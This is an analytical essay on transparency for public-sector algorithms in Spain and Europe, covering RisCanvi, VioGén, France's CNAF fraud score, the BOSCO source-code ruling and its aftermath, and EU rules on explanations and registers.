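Catalonia runs its own prisons and has used RisCanvi in them since 2009. Staff complete a short form for each inmate and, if it indicates a need, a longer one with 43 items about matters such as criminal history, conduct in prison, drug use and family support. The program estimates several risks separately, including violence in prison, self-harm, violent reoffending and failure to return from leave. Staff repeat the assessment during the sentence. The prison's treatment board considers the results when it proposes leave or a more open regime, and the judges who decide on parole also receive them. No score guarantees or rules out release, but an inmate with a high score has to argue for it against an official prediction of risk.

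To test how much such a prediction influences people, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, asked participants to predict whether released prisoners would be back in prison within two years, with and without help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants' predictions were more accurate with the help. Professionals who took part still rejected the idea of leaving such assessments entirely to a program. Because the researchers had built their own version of RisCanvi, the experiment is better evidence of how people use a score than of how the formula used in Catalan prisons works.

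Eticas also audited RisCanvi from outside, in 2024, using interviews with inmates and prison professionals and public data on prisoners and reoffending. It found that inmates often did not know about the system and that staff had little training in how it weighted its items, and it concluded that RisCanvi might be neither fair nor reliable. That conclusion is rightly tentative, because an outside audit of this kind cannot rerun the program on the original cases. This limit does not affect the finding about inmates, who cannot correct the facts behind a score if they do not know it exists.

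The rest of Spain's prisons use an older and simpler tool, a table of risk variables that the authorities have not updated since 1993. The table also informs decisions on leave. According to its *Management Report 2025*, Civio analysed 250 court decisions involving the table and built an online simulator of it. Anyone can enter a prisoner's circumstances and see the score.

VioGén's developers have published its indicators, its method and some of its cut-offs, but one developer declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. The interior ministry has also issued a book on the police assessment, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas. Civio's account of its 2025 lawsuits mentions none over VioGén or RisCanvi, though Civio said it wanted to see the BOSCO result repeated. A request for VioGén's code would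 meet an obstacle that Civio's request for BOSCO's did not, because Spain's transparency law has a separate exemption for the prevention and investigation of crime. A request for RisCanvi's code would fall under Catalan law and could go to GAIP, the commission that released the examiner-selection code in 2017.

### The gaming objection

The objection is sound where people can change what a system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. In 2005, Dutch authorities compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with the living arrangements they had declared. Secrecy protected this check, because a claimant who secretly lived elsewhere and knew about it could have left a tap running.

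Many indicators cannot be gamed. A woman cannot undo having had a baby while on welfare, and a prisoner cannot erase old convictions. The authority should welcome some other changes, such as an inmate giving up drugs to improve his RisCanvi score. An inmate might also rehearse his answers to a psychologist, which is a better reason for discretion about that part of the form. With VioGén, the worry would be that women exaggerate to obtain protection. This did not deter the Basque police from disclosing how they score their own questionnaire for partner violence. One of their chief inspectors told AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that it has 20 questions and a maximum of 48 points, and that more than 24 points means severe risk.

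Knowing the exact weights would let a well-organised fraudster calculate how to score just below the cut-off, whereas a list of indicators shows only which factors count. The objection is therefore stronger against publishing the code of a system in use than against publishing its indicators. It is no reason to withhold the code or the indicators from a court or an auditor bound to confidentiality.

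Every month, France's family-benefits fund, the CNAF, scores households that receive benefits on how likely they are to have been overpaid, and inspectors concentrate on those with high scores. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, requested the code under the French access law. The fund released two versions that it had used between 2010 and 2018 but withheld the current one, arguing that its release would help fraudsters.

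The association published the code in November 2023 with an analysis. The score was a weighted sum of a household's characteristics, converted into a probability, so readers could see which characteristics raised it. Low income, unemployment, receipt of the minimum income benefit, a home in a poor neighbourhood and a high rent relative to income all did, as did combining work with the disability allowance. The association also ran invented households through the formula to show how the score rose as their circumstances worsened.

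Few claimants could exploit this knowledge. Someone who falsely declared a higher income to lower her score would usually lower her benefits as well. The release did not test the objection directly, because the fund had retired both versions before outsiders could read them. But it showed that most of the facts the fund had been protecting were circumstances that people cannot easily change.

The code showed that the fund's score rose with poverty, but it could not show that the score was inaccurate. People with unstable incomes have to report more changes and may make more mistakes, so they may receive more overpayments. Whether that justifies inspecting them more often is a question of fairness that cannot be settled by measuring accuracy. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the system before France's Council of State, arguing that it discriminates.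 To see its full effects, they would also need to know which households the fund inspected, how often inspectors found nothing, and how those results differed between groups.

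## How the BOSCO ruling has been cited and applied

Civio won its case in September 2025 but still did not have the code at the end of the year. It listed enforcing the judgment among its tasks for 2026 and said it would press for the documentation as well as the code. It is unclear whether the ministry has complied since then. Civio's English news page had no announcement of a delivery up to the end of August 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page had no news at all after November 2025. Without a published review of the code, the two errors that Civio alleged remain unproven.

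Under Spain's law on administrative courts, a public body normally has two months from notice of a judgment to carry it out. After that, the winning party can ask the court that first heard the case to enforce the judgment. In the BOSCO case, that is the central court that dismissed Civio's claim in 2021. It can impose repeated fines of 150 to 1,500 euros on the officials responsible.

Slow compliance is common in Spanish transparency disputes. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had not carried out between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at the regional and local levels.

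### A job-matching system in Galicia

The order to release BOSCO's code binds only the parties to the case. Civio reported that when the Supreme Court accepted the appeal in November 2024, it framed the issue as whether the state should release the code of this one program. But lower courts generally follow the Supreme Court's reading of a statute, so the ruling's reasoning can help people who request the code of other programs. No Spanish decision is known to have relied on the BOSCO ruling to order the release of another system's code.

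Galicia's regional government, the Xunta, uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), the Xunta and the region's transparency commission both refuse to disclose the system's model, and Civio has appealed to Galicia's high court. The authorities argue that publishing the model would cost them their "return on investment" and create unspecified security problems.

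The argument about investment is new, and it bears on a point the BOSCO judgment left open. The Supreme Court gave copyright little weight because the ministry had written BOSCO itself, for a public task and outside any market. Disclosure could cost money if Galicia hopes to license its system to other administrations, or if a company has a stake in it. But it is hard to see what income the Xunta would lose if the system only serves the region's own job seekers.

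The security argument looks weaker. Civio believes the Supreme Court has already dismissed it. That goes a little too far, because the judges left the argument open to an authority that can explain what is particularly dangerous about its program. But in BOSCO they found an unspecified danger inadequate. The high court had not ruled when Civio reported the dispute in September 2026.

More cases are likely. The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for litigation on digital rights in Europe, has given Civio 25,000 euros for research in preparation for lawsuits. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, says Civio will file new access requests that cite the judgment, with algorithms in social security and public employment services among the first targets. Civio will record the arguments agencies use to refuse and pick two or three cases to take further. The fund calls this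 mapping "non-compliance with the BOSCO ruling", but the phrase is loose because these agencies were not parties to the case. An agency that refuses without good reason breaks the transparency law, and a judge would have to assess its reason afresh.

### From an example to an authority

Before 2025, writers mostly cited BOSCO as a warning. AlgorithmWatch reported it as a fight over a secret program that had wrongly refused people help, and Cabo used it to explain why a newsroom had turned to the courts. Neither could cite it in support of a right to access source code, because Civio kept losing and the case was, if anything, a precedent for secrecy.

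In a 2025 anti-fraud report, Madrid's city council (Ayuntamiento de Madrid) notes that requests for source code had divided legal opinion and describes the BOSCO ruling as especially relevant to them. (The report dates the ruling to 8 July, which was the day of the hearing.) The report does not decide any request, but it shows a public body outside the dispute using the judgment as a guide to the law. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a commentary for practising lawyers, calls the judgment a "compass" for the control of automated administration.

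No court outside Spain is known to have cited the judgment, although Civio had it translated into English to help spread the precedent abroad. *El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) presents the ruling as one that consolidates algorithmic transparency, and links it to social rights and vulnerability. The article appeared in a Peruvian law journal, but its author works at a university in Seville. Its publication shows that a Latin American journal took an interest in the case, but gives little indication of whether lawyers or officials in the region have used it.

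FSFE has used the ruling in its campaign for governments to publish the software they pay for under free licences, which let anyone study, change and share the code. The ruling supports only part of this demand. It lets a requester study a program, but it upheld the state's copyright and accepted that an authority might forbid the requester to share the code.

### Is code a regulation?

Spanish scholars had been arguing about the legal nature of such programs for years before the Supreme Court took up the question. Andrés Boix Palop, a professor of administrative law in Valencia, gave one side its slogan with the title of his 2020 article, *Los algoritmos son reglamentos* ("Algorithms are regulations"). He argues that a program used to make official decisions works like a regulation because it settles in advance how the authority will treat everyone in a given situation. He says it should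 therefore carry the same guarantees, including a formal adoption procedure, publication, and a chance to challenge it in court.

On this view, the state would have to publish BOSCO's code, as it publishes decrees, so nobody would need to request it. The state could not rely on copyright to withhold it.

BOSCO gives the theory some support. Programmers had to decide, for example, the order in which the program tests an applicant's possible grounds for the discount. Such choices can determine who gets the discount, and suppliers have to follow the result.

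The main objection to treating code as a regulation is that a program has no legal authority of its own. A regulation binds people until a court annuls it or the government repeals it. If BOSCO rejects a widow whom the decree entitles to the discount, the decree prevails and she keeps her right to it. Calling the code a regulation might give a programming mistake legal force it should not have. It would also be impractical, since an authority could hardly run a public consultation every time it fixed a program.

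In 2024, Alejandro Huergo Lora, another professor of administrative law, defended the lower courts' refusals on related grounds. He argued that anyone can judge whether a decision is lawful without knowing how the software reached it. The Supreme Court later rejected this argument.

The Supreme Court's approach lets judges take account of differences between programs, such as a serious security flaw or a company's trade secrets, which automatic publication would not. But it leaves the burden on whoever wants the code. Civio needed seven years to win access to one program, and the Galician dispute shows that an authority can refuse the next request for new reasons. A duty to publish by default, with narrow exceptions, would shift that burden without requiring anyone to decide whether code is a regulation.

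The comparison with regulations is more convincing for risk scores than for BOSCO, because where no statute sets how much each factor counts, the weights in the program are the only general rule.

### Private suppliers and systems that learn

Many public bodies buy their software. A supplier's copyright deserves more weight than the ministry's did in BOSCO, because the company may depend on selling the same product elsewhere. Suppliers may also have trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors know them. The confidentiality terms that the Supreme Court suggested would address much of this concern, because a researcher who may read the code but not share it does the supplier little commercial harm. Italy's Council of State went further in 2019 and ruled that such suppliers could not claim any confidentiality.

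An authority may also not have the code. Freedom-of-information laws cover what public bodies hold, and a company that supplies a finished program, or runs it on its own servers, can keep the source code to itself. In that case, winning an argument about copyright would not get the code released. The authority has to deal with this earlier, in the contract, where it can insist on receiving the code and on the right to show it to others.

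Deciding what to request is harder when a system learns from data, because its source code may contain only general instructions for finding patterns and applying them. How the system treats a particular person depends on the model, meaning the numerical values it has learned from past cases. Two regions could run identical code, train it on different records and rank the same job seeker first in one region and last in the other. Civio's request in Galicia concerns the model, so it may test whether the BOSCO reasoning extends beyond code in the strict sense. The Supreme Court's premise that BOSCO's code contained no personal data may not apply, since a model can sometimes retain details of the people whose records trained it.

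Even a model would not be enough to judge some systems. Civio investigated a program for telling moles from skin cancer and reported that it missed one in three melanomas and mistook one in five harmless moles for cancer. Its developers had trained it almost exclusively on images of white people. Error rates are found by comparing the program's answers with correct diagnoses, and the gap in the training images is found by examining the data, so it would be more useful to request the test results and a description of the training data than the source code.

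### What European law gives the person affected

In February 2025, seven months before the BOSCO judgment, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a different right to know about automated decisions. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her a poor risk. She asked the credit company how it had reached that result.

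The Court held that EU data protection law's requirement of "meaningful information" obliged the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would then weigh the competing interests. Austria could not exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets were at stake.

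As in the BOSCO judgment, no single protected interest decides the matter in advance. But the European right entitles the person whose data the system processed to an explanation, while the Spanish right is open to anybody and can lead to the code itself.

Since Spain's data protection authority has found that BOSCO makes automated decisions, a rejected applicant could try to use the European right to an explanation. This would often help, because a reason is far more useful than the words "does not meet". But it may not have helped the widowed pensioner whom FSFE describes, who applied under the income test although her pension status entitled her to the discount anyway. A truthful explanation might tell her that her income was above the limit, and she could accept this and give up. Someone comparing the source code with the decree would be more likely to notice that the program did not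 check whether she qualified through her pension status.

### Registers of algorithms

People can request a program's code or an explanation of its results only if they know that the program exists. Civio and a coalition called AI Citizen therefore want Spain to create a mandatory national register of algorithms and automated systems that affect decisions on rights, public money or oversight. They also want these systems to be traceable and open to audit. In the region of Valencia, a 2022 transparency law already requires the administration to publish a list of the algorithmic systems that affect its procedures or services, with an understandable description of how each works and its level of risk.

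There is no sign yet of a national equivalent. The government has drafted an open government bill, but Civio fears that putting every reform into a single law will cause deadlock and delay more urgent changes to the transparency law.

The EU's AI Act provides for its own public database, which will cover less than Civio wants. Public authorities will have to register their use of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for deciding who is eligible for essential benefits. Each entry will state the system's purpose, briefly describe its data and operating logic, and summarise the authority's assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, but it will not include the source code. The high-risk rules for such uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

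BOSCO will probably never appear in the EU AI Act's database. The Act's preamble says that AI does not include systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", which fairly describes a program that checks conditions set by decree. The Act may cover police and prison systems such as VioGén and RisCanvi, but their entries would go into a section that supervisory authorities can see but the public cannot, including the women and prisoners whom these systems score.

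A national register like the one Civio proposes could close both gaps, since it would not depend on the EU's definition of AI and could list police systems at least by name and purpose. But it would still consist of functional descriptions. If an entry in 2018 had stated that BOSCO verifies the legal requirements for the electricity discount, Civio would have known that the program existed and which ministry ran it. Civio would still have had to ask for the code to find out whether the program applied those requirements correctly.
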